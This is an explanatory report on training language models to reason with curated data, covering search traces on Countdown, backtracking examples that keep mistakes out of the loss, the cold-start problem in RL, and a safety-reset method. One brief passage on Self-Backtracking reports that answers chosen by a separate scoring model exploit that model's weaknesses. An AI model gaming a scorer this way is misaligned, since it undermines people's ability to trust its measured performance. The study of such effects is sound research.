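# Teaching language models to reason with curated data: backtracking examples, hand-written chains and tree search rollouts

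## Reasoning behaviours and why a model needs some of them before reinforcement learning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It can answer a hard question at once or write out intermediate steps first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) called these steps a chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and researchers now often call them a trace. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the intermediate results it has already written.

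A model's reasoning trace may go straight from question to answer, or it may include checks, abandoned approaches and fresh starts. *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of the recent gains in machine reasoning to such behaviours, which papers call cognitive behaviours, skills or reasoning behaviours. Reinforcement learning can make them more frequent, but only if the model already produces them occasionally, so researchers have tried to teach them beforehand with specially chosen training text. Most of these experiments date from 2024 and 2025 and use open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026.

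### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3, the model that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was built from, learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The DeepSeek-AI team (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that this text included a lot of mathematics and code, which they think is why the model could produce plausible solutions for later training to select from. They also noticed that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have picked up reasoning text from other models during pre-training.

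In this report, "starting model" means the model before any training on curated reasoning data. It may be fresh from pre-training or already tuned to follow instructions. Some papers call either kind a base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on a much smaller set of example responses. It needs relatively little compute because every token of every example provides a training signal. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs that went wrong, describes a healthy run in which a few hundred worked solutions and 313 training steps raised the share of correctly predicted tokens from 75.4% to 93.3%. This measures how well the model imitates the examples, and a model that predicts each next token of someone else's solution can still write malformed answers when it has to produce a whole solution itself. The DeepSeek-AI team argue that human-written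 answers often leave out reflection and verification, so fine-tuning on them can get in the way of good reasoning strategies.

Reinforcement learning (RL) has no target text. The model writes several attempts at a question, a program scores only the final answer of each attempt, not the reasoning, by comparing it with the known answer, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

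### Countdown and five behaviours

Many of the experiments use Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. In Sprague and colleagues' version, the numbers can be used in any order, each at most once. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, chose Countdown because success depends more on search than on mathematical knowledge. A solution may take many tries to find, but a program can check it instantly.

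The running example is an invented puzzle, not one from the papers. The goal is to make 24 from the numbers 3, 6 and 7. A natural first try is 3 × 6 + 7, which gives 25. The solution is (7 − 3) × 6.

Gandhi and colleagues define four behaviours: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Another behaviour, retrying, comes from Sprague and colleagues. The sample lines are invented.

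| Behaviour | What the model does in the trace | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result against the conditions of the problem | "3 × 6 + 7 is 25, and the target is 24, so this fails." |
| Backtracking | Drops a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier point | "Adding the 7 to 18 goes too far. Back to 18, with the 7 still unused." |
| Retrying | Starts the whole solution again after an attempt has ended in an answer | "My answer was 25, which is wrong. Let me solve this again from the beginning." |
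| Subgoal setting | Names an intermediate result to aim for | "First make a 4, then bring in the 6." |
| Backward chaining | Works from the target back to the given numbers | "24 is 4 × 6, and there is a 6, so 3 and 7 must make 4." |

Backtracking happens partway through a solution and keeps the steps before the mistake. Retrying happens after a finished answer, and the new attempt may have little to do with the old one. Sprague and colleagues use "reflection" for checking a finished answer, which is called "verification" here. Verification alone does not correct a wrong answer, so a trace that states that 25 is not 24 and then stops is still wrong.

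All five behaviours are patterns in text. Gandhi and colleagues counted theirs by having GPT-4o-mini label the traces. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 300 papers in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* and caution that a trace may not faithfully reflect the computation that produced the answer. A rise in sentences that sound like checking is therefore weaker evidence than a rise in checks that change the answer.

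### The arithmetic of the reward

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the 3, 6, 7 puzzle. Three of them submit 25. The fourth reaches 25, notices the miss, goes back and finds (7 − 3) × 6. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.25. Training then subtracts the average from each reward:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $A_i$ is the attempt's "advantage", its reward minus the average. The correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The average reflects how difficult the question is, since all four attempts answer the same question.

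The advantage then acts as a multiplier on the change to the model's weights. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, write out the update for this form of RL. Leaving aside a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model, it is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid \text{question},\, y_{i,<t})$$

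The term after the second sum is the direction to move the weights $\theta$ to make token $t$ of attempt $i$ more likely. The multiplier is the same for every token in an attempt, so in the fourth attempt even the words that reject 25 and go back get +0.75. This is how RL can strengthen backtracking although nobody has scored it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here changes the numbers to about +1.73 and −0.58 but keeps their signs.

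Now suppose all four attempts submit the wrong answer, 25. Every reward is zero, so the average reward and all four advantages are zero too. The update multiplies each token's gradient by zero, and the model learns nothing from the question. A failed attempt that checks its work and backtracks sensibly before ending on 23 gets the same zero reward as a careless one. Four correct answers also produce zero advantages, but this does less harm because the model can already solve the problem.

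Scarce successes are nearly as bad as none. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$s(p;G) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. With four attempts and a success rate of one half, 87.5% of groups carry a signal. At one success in a hundred the figure falls to 3.9%, and at one in a thousand to 0.4%. Raising the group size to 64 brings that last figure up to only about 6%, at sixteen times the cost in generated text.

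A model can sometimes answer correctly without showing the behaviour that RL is meant to strengthen. If its rare correct answers all come from lucky first tries, RL makes it better at first tries. Gandhi and colleagues argue that RL amplifies only the behaviours that appear in successful traces, and that this explains why two models of similar size and starting score can respond very differently to identical RL.

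### The cold-start problem

Researchers call the case with no or almost no successes the cold-start problem. Some papers also use "cold start" for the short round of SFT meant to fix it.

Verma reports a first run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, because the task was beyond the model and all attempts within each group scored the same. A token limit that is too low can also prevent learning. In Verma's first attempt at Countdown, a limit of 256 tokens cut off every trace before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model could learn the same puzzle, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3 (a score that combined correctness and format). Finding out why a reward stays at zero therefore requires reading the traces.

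Prakash and Buvanesh tested RL on a task that their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could not do at all. Given a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model had to find the path from the centre to the end of one branch. They tried plain RL and three methods that should cope better with rare rewards, and the success rate stayed at zero with all four. On a smaller star with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods worked. Two of the special methods judge a reasoning step by completing the solution several times from before and after it and comparing the success rates. When every completion fails, the difference is zero, so the comparison gives no training signal.

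Mixing in an equal share of easier puzzles, stars with five branches of five nodes, let the model learn to solve the large star with no change to the algorithm. Two other kinds of easy puzzle failed, and the traces show that the model could solve them without the behaviour the large star required. With two-branch stars in the mix, the model often tried two branches and then committed to an answer. With branches only two nodes long, it looked the answer up in the list of connections and never learned to backtrack.

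Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left out SFT, but Qu (2026) included it in *Primitives and Paths*. Each problem in that paper chains two to four operations on a five-digit string, and each operation either rotates the digits or adds three to the first digit. Qu first taught three small models each operation separately, until they performed both almost perfectly. None of the models then solved any of 150 unseen chained problems, with 64 attempts at each. Qu then gave some copies of the models 100 or 300 worked examples of chained problems and ran the same RL on all the copies. The table gives the share of single attempts that were correct, before and after RL.

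| Worked examples of chaining | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.48 | 0 → 0 |
| 100 | 0.06 → 0.45 | 0.55 → 0.98 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| 300 | 0.75 → 0.99 | 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.19 → 0.87 |

Two of the models stayed at zero without the examples, although they had every component skill. Gemma improved without them, but Qu's training logs show that before RL it had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for RL to build on. A test score of zero therefore does not prove that a model never succeeds.

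Qu's result is good evidence that RL needs some successes to start from. It is weaker evidence about reasoning habits such as backtracking, because the worked examples came from the same task the models then faced. Training on curated reasoning data usually relies on a stronger assumption, that a habit shown on some problems will raise the success rate on others.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), varied how many hard problems a model saw in pre-training. RL added the most, more than 22 percentage points on the deepest problems, when that exposure was limited but not zero. It added only a little when pre-training had already covered the hard problems well.

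Not every RL run needs a round of SFT first. In *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026), a model that looks up documents to answer questions reached about the same final accuracy with and without SFT. However, RL without SFT occasionally collapsed into garbled commands, which never happened after SFT. When every attempt at a task fails, scoring the model's actions as well as its final answer can still give training a direction. *RLVP* (2026) describes four failed attempts at fixing a bug, which receive different scores because there is a bonus for running the tests and a penalty for destructive commands. These extra scores come from direct checks on actions, so they don't depend on later success. The method requires actions that a program can recognise as good or bad, and a sentence in a mathematical trace is harder to score that way.

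### Who writes the traces

If researchers choose to supply examples, these can come from several sources. A program can search through a Countdown puzzle and print its steps, including dead ends. A stronger model can write solutions that backtrack on request. A person can write a few chains by hand, or researchers can select useful reasoning that people wrote on web pages years ago. A search procedure can explore many partial solutions, and its record of right and wrong turns can be rewritten as prose. The model itself can generate attempts, some right and some wrong, for researchers to rearrange. The cases that follow consider who or what wrote the examples, because that affects their cost, their accuracy, and what they teach besides the behaviour.

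Hand-written chains came first. In 2022 Wei and colleagues placed eight worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Each example went step by step to the answer (five tennis balls plus two cans of three makes eleven). This more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It helped only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Having the model write a row of dots instead of the steps brought no gain, so the extra length alone did not explain the improvement.

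The common way to teach a small model to write long, self-correcting traces is now distillation, which means SFT on traces from a stronger reasoning model. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B separately on traces from two teachers, keeping only those with correct answers. With long traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, it scored above 70% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and RL then added more than three points. With short traces from a conventional mathematics model, it scored under 55%, and RL added almost nothing.

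Distillation works, but it requires an existing stronger model. Sprague and colleagues add that the resulting models often struggle outside the subjects that the traces covered. Distillation also makes the cause of any gain hard to identify, because the student learns knowledge and style from the teacher's traces as well as the habit of checking.

Yang and colleagues also compared distillation with constructed traces. They prompted models for separate actions, such as decomposing the problem, taking a step and reflecting on it, and joined the outputs into long traces. With about 200,000 examples of each kind, training on the constructed traces gave 48.2% on MATH-500, and training on the distilled ones gave 54.1%. After RL, the scores were 52.4% and 59.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the gap after RL was much wider, at 19.2% against 34.6%. In this experiment, assembling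 the visible parts of good reasoning did not work as well as using text from a model that already reasoned that way.

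## Search and backtracking traces written by a program

A program that prints its search through a Countdown puzzle is the easiest source of backtracking examples, and its arithmetic is always right. Because the puzzle is simple, researchers can measure fairly precisely what a model learns from the examples.

### Stream of Search

Most later work on such traces builds on *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Its premise is that ordinary training text shows finished solutions and rarely a mistake followed by a recovery, so a language model has little chance to learn how to recover. Gandhi and colleagues therefore wrote out entire searches as text, including the dead ends. A search branches like a tree, so they linearised it by listing the branches one after another.

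The puzzles have four starting numbers and a target between 10 and 100. Each move replaces two numbers with the result of combining them, so a puzzle ends after three moves. With 24 possible first moves, 12 second moves and 4 last moves, there are 1,152 paths. Five starting numbers would have produced traces of up to 60,000 tokens, more than the 4,096 the model could process at once.

Twelve simple solvers played the puzzles. Two of them search depth-first, which means following one line of moves to its end and then backing up to the last point with an untried move. The other ten search breadth-first. They look at all the moves available at one level, keep the best few (between one and five), and continue from those. To decide which moves look best, a solver scores the numbers $n_i$ that a move would leave, using one of two rules, where $T$ is the target and the $f_j$ are its factors:

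$$h_{\text{sum}} = \Big|T - \sum_i n_i\Big| \qquad\qquad h_{\text{factor}} = \min_j \Big|f_j - \sum_i n_i\Big|$$

A lower score is better. Both rules are crude, as the 3, 6, 7 puzzle with target 24 shows. The move 3 × 6 = 18 leaves 7 and 18, whose sum of 25 scores 1 under the sum rule, the best of any first move. The correct first move, 7 − 3 = 4, leaves 6 and 4, whose sum of 10 scores 14. A breadth-first solver using the sum rule discards the correct move even if it keeps five branches. With the factor rule, five branches are enough to keep the move, because 10 is only 2 away from the factors 8 and 12.

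A depth-first solver with the sum rule does reach the solution, after several dead ends. In the Stream of Search format, its trace looks like this, with the middle cut:

```
Current State: 24:[3, 6, 7], Operations: []
Exploring Operation: 3*6=18, Resulting Numbers: [7, 18]
Generated Node #0,0: 24:[7, 18] Operation: 3*6=18
Moving to Node #0,0
Current State: 24:[7, 18], Operations: ['3*6=18']
Exploring Operation: 18+7=25, Resulting Numbers: [25]
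25,24 unequal: No Solution
Moving to Node #0,0
Current State: 24:[7, 18], Operations: ['3*6=18']
Exploring Operation: 18-7=11, Resulting Numbers: [11]
11,24 unequal: No Solution
Moving to Node #0
   (four more first moves, all dead ends)
Current State: 24:[3, 6, 7], Operations: []
Exploring Operation: 7-3=4, Resulting Numbers: [6, 4]
Generated Node #0,5: 24:[6, 4] Operation: 7-3=4
Moving to Node #0,5
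Current State: 24:[6, 4], Operations: ['7-3=4']
Exploring Operation: 6*4=24, Resulting Numbers: [24]
24,24 equal: Goal Reached
```

The traces include the current numbers, the target, the moves so far, each check and each backtracking step. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out the scores and the reasons for skipping a branch. They expected that a model would then learn to judge for itself which positions look promising, and that further training could improve that judgment.

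The full dataset holds 500,000 searches. Only 57.1% reach the target, but Gandhi and colleagues kept the failed ones too. They trained a model of 250 million parameters from scratch on these searches, and a second model of the same size, for the same number of steps, on only the correct moves for each of 500,000 puzzles. On new puzzles, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the model trained on correct moves solved 25.73%, although the second model had seen more correct solutions (500,000 against about 285,000).

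This is a large gap, but the search model could make more attempts. A trace counts as correct if the right path appears anywhere in it, so the search model could try many paths within its 4,096 tokens, while the other model wrote a single three-move answer. The result still shows that a small model can learn to carry out a search in text. The search model also did its own arithmetic, with about two errors per trace, and came close to the average score of the solvers it had learned from.

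Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model on its own output in two ways. In each round of STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), they sampled traces from the model and fine-tuned it on 100,000 correct ones. Three rounds added about 5 percentage points. A form of RL that rewards correct and short traces added about 6. The improved models also solved about 36% of 10,000 training puzzles whose assigned solver had failed, and about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the twelve solvers could solve.

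This approach requires a solver, and nobody has one for mathematics written in ordinary language. A later method, ASTRO, therefore turns a language model's own search tree into text.

### Keeping the mistakes out of the loss

Ordinary fine-tuning on a search trace has a drawback. Training makes every token of the trace more likely, including the tokens of the wrong moves, so the model learns to make mistakes as well as to recover from them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, proposed a way around this called Self-Backtracking. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who joined prompted actions into long traces.)

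Half of their 500,000 training examples are correct solutions. The other half use the same puzzles but end in a mistake. Each of these examples has the beginning of a correct solution, then one wrong step, then a special token that serves as a signal to go back. The example stops there. A program makes the wrong steps, in three kinds and in the ratio 1:2:2. On the 3, 6, 7 puzzle they could look like this:

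- a legal step that leads nowhere, such as 7 − 3 = 4 followed by 6 + 4 = 10
- a sum with the wrong result, such as 7 − 3 = 5
- a step with a number that the puzzle does not contain, such as 7 − 2 = 5

For these examples the loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$-\log p_\theta(\text{correct beginning}\mid x)\;-\;\log p_\theta(\text{signal}\mid x,\ \text{correct beginning},\ a_{\text{err}})$$

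where $x$ is the puzzle and $a_{\text{err}}$ is the wrong step. The wrong step appears only to the right of the bar, as text the model has already read. No term makes the wrong step itself more likely. The model learns to recognise a mistake without getting any practice at making one.

At test time, an outside procedure handles the backtracking. It samples $N$ continuations from the model and keeps those without the backtracking signal as candidates. It picks $\sqrt{N}$ of those with the signal, deletes the last step of each and samples again, for up to $b$ rounds. It then returns the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability. Unlike in Stream of Search, the wrong step is removed from the text.

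The table gives the share of Countdown puzzles solved when the puzzles were new but their targets had appeared in training. The figures for the larger model come from the 2026 conference version of *Step Back to Leap Forward* and are somewhat higher than those in the first version.

| Training data and way of answering | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, one answer | 28.6% | 34.0% |
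| With backtracking examples, one answer | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, no going back ($b=0$) | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| With backtracking examples, 32 samples, one round of going back ($b=1$) | 73.5% | 68.8% |

The examples did not help a model that writes a single answer. Nearly all of the gain appears at $b=0$, when the procedure never backtracks and uses the signal only to discard bad candidates. One round of backtracking adds about 3 points for the smaller model and less than 2 for the larger. More rounds add little because the new attempts are very similar to each other. So on Countdown the method mostly teaches verification rather than backtracking. The model does seem to evaluate its own steps well. When Yang and colleagues instead trained a separate model to pick the best of several answers, the 1B model reached 41.3% with 8 samples but fell to 25.6% with 32,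 which they attribute to answers that exploit the separate model's weaknesses.

Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the correct answers this procedure had found. After three rounds, the 1B model solved 79.6% of puzzles with a single answer averaging 34 tokens, compared with 55.5% and 3,160 tokens for Stream of Search. Answers that short leave no room for false starts, so the final model no longer needed the backtracking that had helped produce good training data.

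Results were different on mazes, where the task was to find the shortest route through a 30 × 30 grid. A 1B model trained only on correct routes solved 50.8%. Adding the backtracking examples raised this to 83.0% with a single answer and no search procedure, and three rounds of training on the model's own correct routes raised it to 95.6%. Yang and colleagues also trained the same model on full search traces, and it reached 88.1% but used nearly 8,000 tokens per maze instead of about 250.

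### Mistakes that the model makes itself

A model's own mistakes may look different from the ones a program invents. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model make the mistakes and uses a program to find them. Its framework, Pyligent, first fine-tunes the model on correct solutions. The model then continues from partly finished solutions, at first close to the end and later from further back, so that the early attempts are short. An exact checker marks every branch that breaks a rule or reaches a dead end. For each failed branch, the program writes a training example that gives the step to return to and the reason. It also keeps the branches that worked.

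When the trained model backtracks, the system deletes the abandoned branch and leaves a short note about what went wrong. The note clearly helped in tests on Sudoku. Without it, the model can lose the record of the failure and repeat it.

Beresnev and colleagues also grade each return, which most studies of backtracking do not. In the table's invented examples, the model has taken steps 1, 2 and 3, and only step 3 is wrong unless stated otherwise.

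| Grade | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | The model names no earlier step to return to | It "returns" to step 3, where it already is |
| Valid | The model returns to a real earlier step, but nothing shows that it needed to | All three steps are right, and it returns to step 1 |
| Correct | The model leaves a wrong step for a right one | It returns to step 1 and throws away step 2, which was fine |
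| Perfect | The model returns to the last right step before the mistake | It returns to step 2 |

The method was tested on three kinds of task. In the hidden graph task, the model has to get from a start to a goal but sees only the moves available from its current position, so it cannot know in advance which move leads to a dead end. The Sudoku puzzles use a 4 × 4 grid. In Blocksworld, the model plans how to restack blocks one at a time. All figures are shares of problems solved.

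| Task | Starting model | Trained on correct solutions only | Trained with failed branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 82% |
| Sudoku, hardest puzzles | Qwen3-4B | 48% | 66% |
| Sudoku, mixed, with a written reason for each step | Qwen3-4B | 31% | 58% |
| Blocksworld | Qwen3-4B | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The hidden graph is the clearest evidence for backtracking in any of these experiments. It can't be solved reliably without going back, and after only 300 training examples, nearly half of the model's returns were perfect. Blocksworld is weaker evidence. The abstract reports a 13-point gain there, but the scores in the results differ by 21 points. The model trained with failed branches solved about a quarter of the test problems that the other model never solved, but it used backtracking in only about 11% of those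 successes. Most of the improvement must have another cause, perhaps the additional correct steps that the exploration produced. On Sudoku, tripling the training on failed branches made the returns more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles solved, so a model can get better at going back without getting better at choosing its next step.

### Backtracking against many short attempts

A long trace with many tries takes more computing to produce than one short answer, so the fair comparison is with a model that uses the same amount of computing to write many short answers. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on Countdown and Sudoku.

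For Countdown, Qin and colleagues used 500,000 puzzles and traces from a depth-first solver with the sum rule, which solved 57% of them. They trained two models from scratch, each with 17 million parameters. The backtracking model learned from the full traces. The direct model learned only from the puzzles that the solver had solved, with everything except the correct moves cut from the traces. The Sudoku boards are 9 × 9, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The Sudoku solver combined depth-first guessing with seven strategies that human players use, and solved 98% of three million boards. The Sudoku models have 38 million parameters.

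At test time the backtracking model writes one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model writes $n$ separate answers, and the puzzle counts as solved if any of them is right. To compare the two, Qin and colleagues estimate the computing needed to write $N$ texts of $T$ tokens each with a model of $L$ layers:

$$\text{cost} = N \cdot L\left(c\,T + d\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the model and $c$ is the fixed amount of compute per token in each layer. The second term grows with the square of the length because the model compares each new token with all the tokens before it. For the 17-million-parameter model, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes about 1.4 times as much compute as 32 answers of 128 tokens, although the number of tokens is the same.

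The direct model did better than the backtracking model at every compute budget on Countdown but worse at every budget on Sudoku, where the backtracking model's lead shrank as the budget grew. In both games, the backtracking model gained less and less from extra compute as its traces became longer.

Counting a puzzle as solved if any answer is right favours the direct model, because it assumes the answers can be checked. This is fine for Countdown and Sudoku, where answers are easy to check. When Qin and colleagues instead took the direct model's most common answer on Countdown, many samples did no better than one. Many short attempts could therefore lose much of their advantage on problems whose answers are hard to check.

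Qin and colleagues blame the Countdown result on two faults in the written search traces. One is that the traces tie the model to a particular way of searching. They counted how many wrong endings each model reached before it found a solution. The backtracking model's count rose and fell with the solver's, and it solved much the same puzzles as the solver. The direct model found most of its solutions within ten attempts, far fewer than the solver needed. The direct model kept improving from 3 million to 144 million parameters, but the backtracking model did not, since it was already close to the 57% of puzzles that the solver could solve. Mixing traces from 32 search strategies raised the backtracking model's score, but not clearly above the direct model's.

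The other fault is that the traces are too wordy, because they include even the steps that the model could work out without writing them down. Qin and colleagues removed the last step of each branch from the training traces and trained a new backtracking model on the result. It solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, against 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model. It solved 41 puzzles that the original had failed, but failed 19 that the original had solved. Even with only 200 test puzzles, a paired difference of this size is unlikely to be luck.

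They attribute the opposite result on Sudoku to the depth of the search. A Countdown puzzle takes three moves, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 cells to fill, so a direct answer has many more places to go wrong. To test this, they made Countdown deeper by stacking two puzzles, so that the first had to produce a number for the second. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets it fell behind. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The backtracking model's lead shrank with the 38-million-parameter models, but the effect was unclear with smaller ones. Depth seems to matter, though the two games differ in other ways, including how good the teacher was.

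Qin and colleagues then continued training both Countdown models with RL (GRPO) on the same puzzles as before. The backtracking model improved at every budget. With 4,096 tokens, it went from solving 51% of puzzles (102 of 200) to nearly 70%, well above the 57% of the solver that generated its training data. Its search also became less like the solver's, and the two no longer solved the same puzzles after the same number of mistakes.

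After RL, the direct model solved a little over 40% of puzzles on its first try, much more than before. Almost all of these were puzzles it could already solve at least once in 64 tries, and RL made those occasional successes reliable. But its answers also became more alike, so additional tries helped very little, and with many tries it did worse than before RL.

These results support teaching backtracking before RL. However, after RL the backtracking model only reached about the level that the direct model had reached before RL when given many attempts and a checker. The case for backtracking traces is strongest for deep problems and for problems where checking many answers is difficult.

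### Do these models search or only imitate searching?

Yang and colleagues object that a model trained on search traces achieves only a "superficial" imitation of search. A search program can return to an earlier state and discard what came after it, but a language model cannot erase what it has written, so each new token depends on all the earlier ones, including dead ends. They argue that this is why such models loop, misstate the current position and write far more than they need to.

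The problem with erasing is less serious than it sounds. In the Stream of Search format, a line after every return restates the numbers left and the moves made so far. A model that continues correctly from this line does what the solver does but uses more tokens. Stream of Search models made few errors of this kind, and only about 0.8% of the states they explored were invalid. When Yang and colleagues let their system erase wrong steps on Countdown, it gained only 2 to 3 points.

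One objection to training on solver traces is that the model may learn only its teacher's habits. For Stream of Search, Gandhi and colleagues measured the overlap between the positions the model visited and those each solver visited, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was highest, at 0.57, with the depth-first solver that uses the sum rule, and as low as 0.27 with one of the breadth-first solvers. So the model had not simply copied one solver, and it later solved some puzzles that none of them could. Qin and colleagues found much closer copying, but their model had only one solver to learn from. Their result after RL is the best evidence against the objection, because rewards for correct answers pushed the model beyond the fairly faithful imitation that fine-tuning alone had produced.

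The number of layers in a model may also set a limit that better data cannot remove. To back out of nested branches, a model has to remember where each one started, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, argue that the number of layers limits how many levels it can track. They trained 54 small models on Countdown searches. On depth-first puzzles, doubling a model's width without adding layers changed the best score by less than one point. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the mathematical argument rests on an assumption about what one pass through the layers can do, and they fitted the predicted ceiling to the same 54 models.

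### Traces for proofs and for safety

Search traces can consist entirely of valid statements. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) studies logical proofs, where the model has to derive a goal from given facts and rules. A\* is a classical search algorithm that always continues from the most promising point, judged by the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost. Its traces contain detours, but every inference in them is valid. Before training, Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters could prove almost nothing. After SFT on A\* traces and then RL, the 3B model wrote fully correct proofs for up to 93.5% of problems in ProofWriter, a set of short logic puzzles, compared with 79.6% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 with examples in its prompt. On a second set of problems with many more possible inferences, traces made with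 perfect knowledge of the remaining cost taught the 3B model to write short proofs, but it got fewer of them right than after training on traces from a search with no estimate. A trace without wrong turns seems hard to imitate, because the text doesn't show how the algorithm chose each step. This resembles the weak result for clean solutions in Stream of Search. There was a similar trade-off in RL, where rewarding only correctness generally gave the most correct proofs, while rewards based on A\* gave shorter proofs but somewhat lower accuracy.

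The same idea can stop a model partway through a harmful answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, taught models to write a reset token when an answer starts to become unsafe, then begin again with a safe one. The user sees only what comes after the reset. As in Self-Backtracking, training leaves the unsafe beginning out of the loss, so the model does not become more likely to write it. SFT alone reduced the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B on about 1,000 risky prompts only from 5.3% to 4.8%, and the model used the reset in only 0.2% of cases. A further stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) raised the use of the reset to about 50% and cut unsafe answers to 1.5%. The same stage without resets left the rate at 5.2%. Zhang and colleagues note that the trained model also resets some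 safe answers, which delays the reply by about a second on prompts like these.

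## Fine-tuning on backtracking examples written by another model

A program can write search traces only for tasks it can solve, whereas a strong language model can attempt almost any problem and can follow instructions to use one reasoning habit and avoid another. For their 2025 study of cognitive behaviours, Gandhi and colleagues therefore had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write small sets of examples. They wanted to explain why two models of about the same size got very different results from the same RL training.

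### The same RL, two results

The two models were the base versions of Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each went through 250 steps of RL on Countdown, with four attempts at every puzzle and at most 1,024 tokens per attempt. Half of the puzzles had three starting numbers and half had four. A correct answer earned 1 point, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1.

The RL algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplifies. PPO subtracts a second network's prediction of the reward from the actual reward, whereas GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. PPO still has the cold-start problem, because if every attempt fails, the second network soon learns to predict failure and the difference shrinks to zero.

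Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores on Countdown. Around step 30, Qwen's traces became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. It finished at about 60%, while Llama finished at about 30%. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Qwen run with the same algorithm and number of steps and reached about 58%. The gap also appeared when *OctoThinker* (2025) applied RL on mathematics problems to the same two models. Qwen improved on both easy and hard tests, while Llama gained little, got worse on GSM8K, and produced traces that grew to as many as 4,096 tokens.

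Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that, before RL, Qwen-2.5-3B solved only 5% of their three-number puzzles and 1% of their four-number puzzles. It tended to write one random expression after another until it ran out of space. Three numbers allow at most 108 essentially different expressions, so ten random guesses would succeed nearly 10% of the time. A trace with ten guesses is therefore far more likely to earn a reward than a trace with one, which makes a habit of trying again valuable from the start.

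### Counting behaviours with a classifier

For each trace, Gandhi and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini four questions, one per behaviour. Each question came with examples and asked for the number of distinct occurrences. One of the examples for verification was "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22". They then averaged the counts over many traces. Take this invented trace for the 3, 6, 7 puzzle:

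> 3 × 6 + 7 is 25, not 24. That doesn't work, so I'll go back to the start. 7 − 3 is 4, and 4 × 6 is 24, which is the target.

The classifier should report two verifications, one backtrack and nothing else.

Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviours on Countdown much more often than Llama-3.2-3B, and more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over twenty times as many parameters. The large Llama generally showed them more often than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked. During RL, Qwen verified and backtracked more as its accuracy rose, while the small Llama still rarely showed any of the four behaviours.

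These counts fit the idea that a model must already have the behaviours for RL to work, but they don't prove it. Qwen and Llama learned from different pre-training data, and the behaviours could be a sign of some other advantage. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours directly.

### The examples Claude wrote

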